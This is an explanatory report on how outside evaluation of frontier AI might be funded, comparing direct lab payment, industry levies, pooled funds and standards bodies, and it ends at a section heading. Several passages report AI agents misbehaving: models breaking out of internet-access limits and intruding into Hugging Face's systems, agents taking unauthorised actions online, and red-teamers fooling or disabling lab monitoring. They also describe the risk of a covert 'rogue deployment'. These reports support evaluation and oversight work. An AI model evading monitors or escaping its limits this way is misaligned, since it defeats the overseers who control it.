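# Funding a Frontier-AI Evaluation Body Through Member Levies, and Keeping Its Budget Independent of Any One Lab

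## Who evaluates frontier AI and who pays for it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, are called labs. Each lab tests its own models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Because a lab has an interest in a good result, outsiders also test the models, and some examine how the lab runs its safety work. An outsider who does either job is called an evaluator.

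A frontier AI lab usually decides whether an evaluator gets access to its models, and it often pays for the evaluation. One proposal is to replace this arrangement with a common body or fund that every lab would pay for under a fixed formula, so that no single lab could reward an evaluator for a favorable verdict or punish it for a harsh one.

### What an outside evaluation involves

In the simplest evaluation, the evaluator gets access to one model, often before release, sets it a batch of tasks and scores the results. Much current work concerns agents, meaning models that act on a computer over many steps with little supervision. A single run can last hours, and the evaluator has to repeat it many times because results vary.

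METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has examined models from several labs, carried out a much larger exercise in early 2026, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026). Its staff had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how those companies used them. They ran six benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks), four of them METR's own, and set eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. They also collected incidents of misbehaviour, some of which the labs had reported only to METR. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and managed with modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. METR concluded that agents inside the labs could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group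 of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. Testing only public products would probably not have supported either finding.

Some evaluations are closer to peer review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) checked one part of an Anthropic risk report and drew on non-public material, including a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

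*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to a financial audit. An auditor would verify a lab's safety and security claims and judge its practices as a whole, using model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. The paper defines four levels of assurance. By its account, the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two, where an auditor could begin to rule out deception by the lab, are not yet feasible. Many of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate models or promote auditing, so they have some stake in the market they describe. Still, if they are right, a funding body set up today would be paying partly to develop audit methods that do not yet exist.

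The dollar cost of all this is hard to establish. When labs do give outside evaluators access, Brundage and colleagues write, they typically use bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Some of the inputs are known, however, including staff. The METR team that began working inside Anthropic in October has six researchers, according to Dmytro Syzov (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data.

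Evaluators also need computing power and secure machines. Labs charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text, and long agent runs use a great many tokens. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed in August that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, across 10 of 122 evaluation runs.

Money cannot easily buy an evaluator access to a lab's models. Without an invitation from the lab, even a well-funded evaluator can test only what the public can use. Invited evaluators also complain about the terms of their access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of labs that withheld details of their models or allowed very little time for the work.

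The largest published sum comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluators who work inside labs. That averages at least $200 million a year from each company. Because these are expected investments, and one of the firms has a business to build, they shouldn't be read as the price of evaluating one lab.

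### Who pays at present

Labs pay for some evaluations themselves. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government money would be better and that neither exists yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Labs also subsidize evaluators with free model access and tokens. METR accepts both but takes no money from labs, according to TechFeed. An evaluator could in principle raise money elsewhere to buy tokens, but nobody sells access to unreleased models.

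Philanthropic donors cover METR's payroll and other cash costs. METR's progress report credits "generous support from donors" for hires ranging from new PhDs to an experienced chief operating officer. Donor funding means the lab has no payment to withhold, but the evaluator then depends on donors, whose priorities can change.

Governments use taxpayers' money to run their own evaluators. The main ones are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. A US presidential order of 2 June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but participation is voluntary for developers (Newsday, 2026). The framework behind the order was confidential, and in September a group of policy advocates asked the President to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public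 Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

So labs have nearly the same control over access to their models, even though who pays for evaluations varies considerably. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on vendors that companies select. That is too strong, because government institutes and the donor-funded METR also evaluate models, but they too see unreleased models only when a lab agrees.

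### Terms for the alternatives

Five terms recur in proposals to change this, most of them borrowed from finance.

- Issuer-pays is an arrangement in which the party under judgement chooses and pays the judge. A company that wants to sell bonds, for example, hires a credit-rating agency to rate them.
- A levy is a charge on every member of an industry, set by a published formula instead of firm-by-firm negotiation. If every lab owed 0.1% of its yearly revenue to an evaluation body, that would be a levy.
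- A pooled fund is a common account into which many firms pay and from which evaluators draw their fees. Six labs might pay into one account, and an administrator might then use it to send an evaluator to any of the six.
- A self-regulatory organisation, or SRO, is a private industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, often under a government supervisor. American stockbrokers answer to one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees.
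- A firewall is any rule that stops a payer from influencing an evaluator's selection, budget, pay or findings. Anthropic's promise not to veto METR's publications is a firewall around findings.

An industry could have a levy that pays for a self-regulatory organization (SRO) but no pooled fund for outside evaluators, or it could have a pooled fund that relies on voluntary donations instead of a levy. A levy alone also doesn't stop a lab from choosing its own evaluator. Preventing that requires separate rules that keep labs out of the selection.

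### What a payer can influence

Kalkar and colleagues write that labs largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. Three of a payer's powers matter most for funding.

Whoever pays for an evaluation can influence who gets the work. A lab that picks its own evaluator can choose one with a record of favourable findings, or one whose methods find few problems. The lab can then get a favourable result even if no evaluator distorts its findings. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop labs from shopping for favourable auditors.

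A payer can also influence the evaluator's current and future earnings. The fee for the current job may matter less to the evaluator than the prospect of another job, or of other business from the same client. Accenture, for example, already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, according to Stanciuc. Owning shares in the lab could also influence an evaluator, so Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists holding no equity in the lab among the conditions of independence.

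METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic's influence over publication came with the access it gave METR for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than the narrow categories it described in October. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster, which may well be right. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had been made, so readers know that evidence is missing and roughly where, but they cannot check the reasoning.

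The newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic could not revoke at its discretion. The essay is polemical and predates the announcement of METR's detailed terms, but it seems right that a lab can end an evaluator's access if nothing obliges the lab to grant it. A levy would leave labs with that power unless it came with a duty to grant access.

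### One lab's influence and the industry's influence

The concern so far has been a single lab putting pressure on a single evaluator. Labs can also act together to put pressure on the whole evaluation field, and safeguards against one kind of pressure may do nothing to prevent the other.

If one lab supplies $8 million of an evaluator's $10 million annual budget, everyone at the evaluator knows that a harsh report puts four-fifths of the budget at risk, even if the lab never makes a threat. If five labs instead each owe $2 million under a mandatory formula, and someone else assigns the work, a lab that dislikes its report still owes $2 million the next year and so has no leverage over the evaluator's income.

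However, all five labs would probably still prefer cheap, quick tests and pass marks that their current models already meet. If they control the board that sets the levy formula, they can vote to halve the levy, and the evaluator loses $5 million even though no lab has singled it out. They can also leave the budget alone and write a lenient standard, and an honest evaluator will then certify that every lab complies. The labs need not conspire to do this, since five safety departments with similar problems and deadlines may settle on the same lenient standard in good faith.

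A compulsory funding formula, assignment by a third party and multi-year budgets are useful against pressure from one lab. Resisting pressure from all the labs together depends on who outside the industry has power over the standard and the total budget, whether that is a government supervisor or a board that the labs do not appoint. A pooled fund can even make collective pressure easier to apply, because the labs can negotiate over one budget together instead of many separate contracts.

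Labs are rivals, however, and do not always want the same thing. A lab that has already spent heavily on safety may favour a strict standard because its competitors would struggle to meet it. How often such rivalry would outweigh the labs' shared interest in leniency is an empirical question, and may depend on how many labs there are.

### How the question became pressing in 2026

In January, Brundage and colleagues called for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the labs they audit. Over the summer, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and others called for a common body, and Illinois passed a law that will require yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. By September, a run of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems had raised the pressure considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that month to give evaluators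 access like an employee's, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

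- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to later laws that leaves tougher regulation possible.

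On 4 October, Trump announced a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed deadlines with them (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement the controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have a board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

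Both kinds of influence are present in this arrangement. Each company hires its own auditor, which is a plain case of issuer-pays. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which gives the whole industry a say in what the auditors will measure. The timing adds to the problem, because the labs choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due.

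Supporters of outside evaluation disagree about how to fund it, and they hold four main positions. Some would let labs keep paying evaluators directly, under contracts that protect the evaluators, because no other payer is ready. Others would have the industry fund a standards body through member levies, like the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI. A third group would have labs pay into a common fund, with an independent administrator assigning and paying the evaluators. A fourth would take no money from labs and rely on taxpayers or philanthropists.

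## The case for labs paying evaluators directly

A lab and an evaluator can sign a contract in a few weeks. A levy on frontier AI would need a formula, someone with authority to collect the money and an office to spend it, and none of these exists yet. Supporters of direct payment rely heavily on this difference in speed, and the incidents of 2026 have made delay look riskier. In the worst known case, OpenAI models in internal testing got around limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

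The rules already in place also leave the hiring to labs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Illinois audit law requires large developers to "annually retain a third party". The White House Accord's signatories are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and a lab that waited for a pooled fund would miss that date.

### Access and skill

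Embedded evaluators are outside evaluators who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues want labs to start hosting them now. Many of the risks they worry about depend on a lab's live systems, such as the software that monitors its agents, and an evaluator who only sends questions to a model over the internet can't examine those systems. Embedded evaluators can also ask the engineer responsible about a surprising result, and they already know the systems if something later goes wrong.

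Labs have reason to resist on-site evaluation, because an evaluator will see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and may come across something embarrassing or unlawful. A contract can settle in advance what the evaluator may see, what may leave the building and who is liable for a leak. A lab is presumably more willing to admit a firm it picked than one a committee sent.

This argument supports contracts more strongly than it supports payment. METR has had deep access at both Anthropic and OpenAI without charging either. It needed each lab's consent and agreed terms, which a lab could in principle also give to an evaluator paid by someone else.

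Supporters also expect labs to be good judges of evaluators' skill. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that reviewers need expertise suited to the systems they assess, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An agent, for example, is a model plus the software around it, and an evaluator who tests only the model can miss what the software adds. A lab's engineers know which evaluators understand agents, while an administrator assigning work in rotation might not.

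Whether competition among evaluators rewards skill depends on what the lab is buying. A lab that wants to find the holes in its monitoring before a misbehaving model does should hire the best attacker available, because it is paying to have faults found. Companies buy penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break into their systems, for the same reason. But if the lab needs a published verdict to satisfy a regulator or reassure investors, a long list of faults hurts it, and a less thorough evaluator becomes more attractive. Direct payment therefore looks much safer for tests meant to find holes than for published verdicts.

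The usual precedent is accounting, where companies have long chosen and paid their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditors and penetration testers as evidence that firms can share secrets with outsiders under controlled terms. But they also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an AI auditor's accreditation. The accounting precedent therefore supports letting labs pay evaluators only if such a supervisor exists, and AI does not yet have one.

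### Anthropic's contract with Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly to evaluate its models, with each company planning to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test the safeguards around them. Anthropic says embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. It also says no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. For now, the two companies have to settle those questions between themselves.

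Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code and has a good deal of other business with Anthropic. In an earlier partnership, the two firms agreed to invest jointly in a centre inside Accenture that designs products for large companies based on Claude, Anthropic's model. TechInformed reports that the deal included training for 30,000 Accenture employees, and that the firms are developing products together for banks, health care and the public sector. A damaging report on Claude's safety could make those products harder to sell.

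Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI eight days before its Anthropic deal, and named OpenAI as one of its primary AI partners. Accenture could lose Anthropic's business and still have plenty of AI work, so Anthropic's hold over it is weaker than it appears from the sums involved. But a consultancy that sells several labs' models has an interest in customers trusting frontier AI generally, and that interest can matter even if no lab applies pressure.

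Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. It aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help embedded evaluators, and EconoTimes reports that the proposal will cover who funds them, what they can see and how they stay independent. The case for direct payment is therefore strong for the next year or two but much weaker for a permanent arrangement.

### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

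Under METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, six METR staff have employee-like access, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. This has most of the features of a direct contract except the fee. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), from the French technology site Clubic, makes the stronger claim that the company will not be able to silence them. That is true of METR's conclusions but less clearly true of the evidence, because Anthropic decides whether a passage falls within the agreed categories for redaction, according to EconoTimes.

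METR has used its freedom to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold already. A lab would rather not have that published, but Anthropic allowed it, even though the review's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

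It is uncertain how far this applies to paid evaluators. METR risked losing future access by disagreeing, but it had no fee to lose. An evaluator with a large contract up for renewal would have risked losing both access and fees.

OpenAI's equivalent is less settled. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators employee-like access shortly after Anthropic's Dario Amodei did, but Charnock and colleagues note that only Amodei committed to an ongoing arrangement. So far, OpenAI has only hosted visits. In July and August, staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in its offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A second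 visit went better. METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

A lab has more influence over visiting evaluators than over a standing team, because every visit needs a new invitation. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, mainly because models and safeguards change quickly. They also recommend that evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and that labs give the evaluator a reason whenever they refuse a request for information. But a standing team is more secure than a visiting one only if the lab can't end the arrangement whenever it likes.

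### Safeguards in the contract

Since the lab remains the payer, this position depends on rules that limit what its money can do.

Evaluators have written some of these rules themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and disclosure in outside evaluations. In 2026 the Forum followed this with an open letter on embedded evaluators, which asks labs to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". When negotiating with a lab, an evaluator can refuse a bad clause by pointing to a common standard that its competitors also follow. But a private standard binds only those who adopt it, and evaluators wrote this one to restrain themselves.

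A conflict register is a published list of the ties between an evaluator and the labs it examines. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Under its policy, staff decide which conflicts matter by writing down the full details and asking whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The test rightly takes the reader's point of view, but METR's own staff have to guess what the reader would think. SE Gyges disagrees with their judgment, and argues that if METR were held to the independence rules for accountants, it would probably have to step aside from Anthropic work, largely because of its staff's social ties.

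Brundage and colleagues would require auditors and labs to disclose financial relationships, and would require cooling-off periods for people moving between them in either direction.

Limiting the share of income that may come from one client goes further than disclosure, since it reduces what the evaluator stands to lose. Consider an evaluator that earns $10 million a year in fees, with $6 million from Lab A and $2 million each from Lab B and Lab C. If a rule caps any one client at 40% of income and the other two labs pay the same as before, the evaluator can keep only about $2.7 million of Lab A's work, which is 40% of the new $6.7 million total. It would have to give up a third of its income. To keep all of Lab A's work, it would need another $5 million from elsewhere, bringing its total to $15 million.

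With only three clients, the cap can't go much lower, because at least one of them must supply a third or more of the total. The international code of ethics for accountants requires extra safeguards when a listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years running. An evaluator that worked for six frontier labs, all paying the same, would still get nearly 17% from each. A specialist in frontier AI would therefore need donations, government contracts or customers in other industries to stay under the accountants' threshold.

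Accenture would easily pass a cap measured across the whole company. Its revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year, so even if it received all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion as fees, that would be a small share of the total. Such a cap could push work away from small specialists and towards large consultancies, which are also the firms most likely to have other dealings with the labs. Measuring Anthropic's share of revenue within Faculty, the unit that does the evaluating, would be more informative.

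The remaining safeguard is a ban on selling other services to the lab under evaluation. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 similarly bars American accountants from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, because an auditor might go easy on a client to protect a bigger consulting contract.

But a ban worded like that would miss much of Accenture's relationship with Anthropic. Accenture buys Claude Code and develops products jointly with Anthropic for other customers, and neither is a service sold to Anthropic. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's independence rules for auditors are broader, restricting business relationships with an audit client as well, but they let the auditor be an ordinary customer. Under a similar rule for AI, Accenture could probably keep using Claude Code but would have to choose between the joint products and the evaluation work.

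### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A reader who learns that Accenture and Anthropic build products together knows to be wary of Accenture's report, but can't tell whether the connection softened any finding, or by how much, and so can't correct for the bias.

The social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman makes a broader version of this complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). He maps the ties between labs, charities and the Forum's members, and asks how people would react if oil companies stood in the labs' place. He thinks the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that an evaluator can't simply declare itself independent. His map mostly covers donors and staff who change jobs, and he doesn't show that any of these ties altered a finding. Still, if readers should worry about money that reaches an evaluator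 through a charity, they should worry at least as much about a fee the lab pays directly.

Supporters of direct contracts reply that an evaluator's main asset is its reputation. An evaluator caught hiding one lab's problems would have little to sell to the others, because its favorable reports would no longer reassure anyone. The right to publish strengthens the incentive to report honestly, since outsiders can inspect the work and an evaluator can show that it has contradicted a client.

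Reputation is a good check on evaluators where their mistakes come to light. If an evaluator approves a monitoring system and an agent slips past it a month later, everyone can see that the evaluator missed something. Judgements about catastrophic risk are harder to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that labs rarely make claims precise enough to verify or refute. An evaluator that was too lenient about such a risk might keep its reputation for years because nothing had gone wrong yet.

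Cotra proposes publishing the evidence so that safety standards don't have to rest on somebody's private judgement. Redactions limit this, as they did in METR's October study of research acceleration, where some were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator that hoped to keep a client could choose the mildest without writing anything false, and nobody outside the lab could object.

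Better contracts could reduce this problem. Charnock and colleagues would give the lab only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, leave editorial control with the evaluator and have the evaluator state whether any redaction affects its conclusions. A contract could go further and send disputed redactions to an outside referee instead of letting the lab decide. But the lab has to agree to these terms, and an evaluator that insists on them may lose the work to one that doesn't.

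## The case for a standards body financed by the industry

If one body set the terms for every lab and was funded by the whole industry, a lab would gain little by seeking out a lenient evaluator. By the summer of 2026 Google was proposing such a body, and the heads of several rival companies had spoken well of the idea. Google based its proposal mainly on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization, which its members fund.

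### Hassabis's proposal

The best-known version comes from Hassabis's personal essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a standards body under federal oversight. It would develop safety tests for frontier models, working with federal agencies and national laboratories on the tests related to national security. It would also decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmarks that it keeps up to date.

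Labs would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis also thinks the body could coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

He covers funding in one sentence, writing that it "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. That is a good reason for a large budget, but it leaves open how large the budget should be, what formula would divide it, and who would pay whatever the industry doesn't.

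The essay asks that the board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Without that majority, industry members could outvote the independents on the budget. Hassabis also told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

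The body's funding looks least secure during the voluntary stage. A lab that can decline to submit a model can presumably also decline to pay, so the body would have a reason to make its first tests easy. Hassabis expects to develop those tests in consultation with the labs, and only later to build tests that the labs haven't seen and so can't train their models to pass. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical argument for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise timetable for making the system compulsory.

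### Google's paper and the Treasury plan

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would fund it, a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would supervise it, and its board would mix independent directors with industry representatives. Google did not specify which group should have the majority or provide a levy formula.

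The FARO would begin with much less testing than Hassabis's body. Each lab would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether the lab had followed it. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, and the lab could respond to their findings before the report became final. The report would then go to the FARO in confidence. Walker (2026) described these audits as voluntary when announcing the paper in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

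So the industry would jointly fund the FARO as a standards body, but each lab would still hire its own auditor, as in an issuer-pays model. In one respect this is weaker than METR's terms at Anthropic, because METR can publish its conclusions and auditors under the FARO could not. Google expects audits of the models themselves to come once standards exist and says independent auditors should perform them, but it doesn't say who should choose or pay those auditors.

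The two plans would also need very different budgets. A body that reads audit reports can manage with a small staff, but one that runs long agent tests on every frontier model has to buy a lot of computing power. Industry funding could therefore mean a small subscription under the first plan and a substantial levy under the second.

A government version surfaced three days after Hassabis's essay. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal, cited unnamed people who said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, as FINRA does. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would be funded.

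Under Bessent's plan, Wall Street firms as well as AI companies would help set the standards. Banks worry about attacks by AI systems, so they might press for stricter tests than the labs would choose on their own. Banks could also share the cost, though nobody has reported a proposal for this.

### Thomas's design for the board and the budget

The legal writer Mark Thomas supplied much of the missing detail in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, which the law and security site Lawfare published on 30 July 2026.

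Under the proposal, Congress would require every American developer of a frontier model to join the standards body. At first, a frontier model would be one trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold at the time. A supervising agency, built from part of CAISI, would control the threshold so that existing members couldn't change it to suit themselves.

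Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Thomas borrows FINRA's independence test, which rules out anyone with a material business relationship with a member. Member companies would elect the industry governors together, so no lab would have its own seat. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

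The appointment process is less reassuring. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents would each have to approve them. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule also gives the industry a veto. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, three industry governors could block any candidate they found too critical. The supervisor could reject a candidate but couldn't appoint one.

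The body would then set its own budget and send it to the supervisor for approval. Thomas prefers this to annual appropriations from Congress, which he considers unstable. But he points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so the supervisor would be open to political pressure. An administration friendly to the labs could refuse a budget increase, and one that disliked the body could try to underfund it.

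Thomas proposes that the law set a minimum and a maximum for the charge that finances the body, each a percentage of spending on computing power. The minimum would prevent underfunding, and the maximum would stop the body from growing without restraint. However, he doesn't specify the percentages, and a very low minimum would protect very little.

### Charging the companies that supply computing power

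In April, Thomas (2026) proposed in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that AI labs pay fees. By July he instead wanted to charge compute providers, the companies that supply computing power, and have them pass the cost on to all their customers. This would also raise money from the use of foreign models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, whenever they ran on American infrastructure.

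Suppose, for illustration, that customers spend $200 billion a year on computing power and the law limits the charge on providers to between 0.1% and 0.3% of their sales. The body's budget must then fall between $200 million and $600 million. The board asks for $400 million, the supervisor approves it, and every provider owes 0.2% of its sales. A provider with $50 billion in sales pays $100 million and adds that sum to its customers' bills. A lab that rents $10 billion of computing power from various providers bears $20 million, or 5% of the budget.

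If five labs had split the same budget equally, each would have paid 20%, so having more payers reduces the lab's share. The lab also cannot withhold payment, because the provider owes the money. It could reduce its contribution only by using less computing power, which would hurt its own business far more than it would hurt the body.

The labs would pay the smallest share if the charge covered ordinary cloud computing, but then a hospital that rents servers for its appointment system would help pay for tests of frontier AI. A charge on AI chips alone would be fairer to the hospital but would leave the labs paying a larger share. Thomas doesn't define the base of the charge precisely enough to settle this. Because his limits are percentages, a slump in spending would also lower the guaranteed minimum. If spending in the example fell by 30%, the minimum would drop from $200 million to $140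 million, even if the models were just as dangerous.

A harder problem is that some of the largest compute providers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also build AI models. In the example, a provider with $50 billion in sales would pay a quarter of the body's budget while the body was testing that provider's models. The provider couldn't legally withhold the payment, but it could dispute the calculation or go to court, and a delay in so large a payment would hurt the body. The provider would also have a lot of influence in any debate in Congress over the permitted range.

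Cloud companies would have a less obvious advantage in how spending is defined. Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, largely on its own chips, so no outside supplier bills it for the computing. Unless the law put a price on internal use, Google could avoid a charge that a rival paid on every rented chip. A cloud provider might also absorb the charge for its own AI division and pass it on in full to competing labs.

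Legislators could deal with much of this by applying one rate to all computing power, whether the provider sells it or uses it, and having the supervisor check the figures. Ownership is a harder problem. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI, so a provider may care about the results of a lab it doesn't run. Thomas expects independent governors to guard against blocs of companies that own parts of each other, but if compute providers paid the levy, those blocs would include the body's main funders.

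### The labs' plan for a body without government oversight

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body, an idea that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Most other details come from unnamed sources. On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. By early December the companies had not announced a launch.

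Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a federal role. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order stalled because it lacked support inside the administration. A fuller account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

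李 lists four planned functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before deployment;
- setting rules for how labs report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require in practice;
- setting qualifications for independent auditors.

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members doubt it has the resources to keep up. Membership is also unsettled. The group does not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of assessments, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The standards would be voluntary, according to now財經's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, and Stan notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

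The three companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). 李 lists Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, among the candidates for scientific adviser, but adds that the group had not contacted everyone on its list. A paid post would be hard to reconcile with METR's refusal to take money from labs.

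No budget, funding formula or list of payers for SAFA had become public by early December. If the three founders split the cost equally, losing one would remove a third of the funding, and nothing reported so far would stop a founder from leaving after a result it disliked. Pooling the money would then give SAFA little protection from any one lab. A binding commitment to several years of payments would help, and the founders could sign one without waiting for Congress.

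Two days before OpenAI's statement, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to the dominant labs writing them. His charge has some force against a body whose three founders would help decide which of their competitors' models need testing. It would have less force if the founders gave up control of the threshold for testing, as Thomas proposes.

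### The Council on Foreign Relations critique

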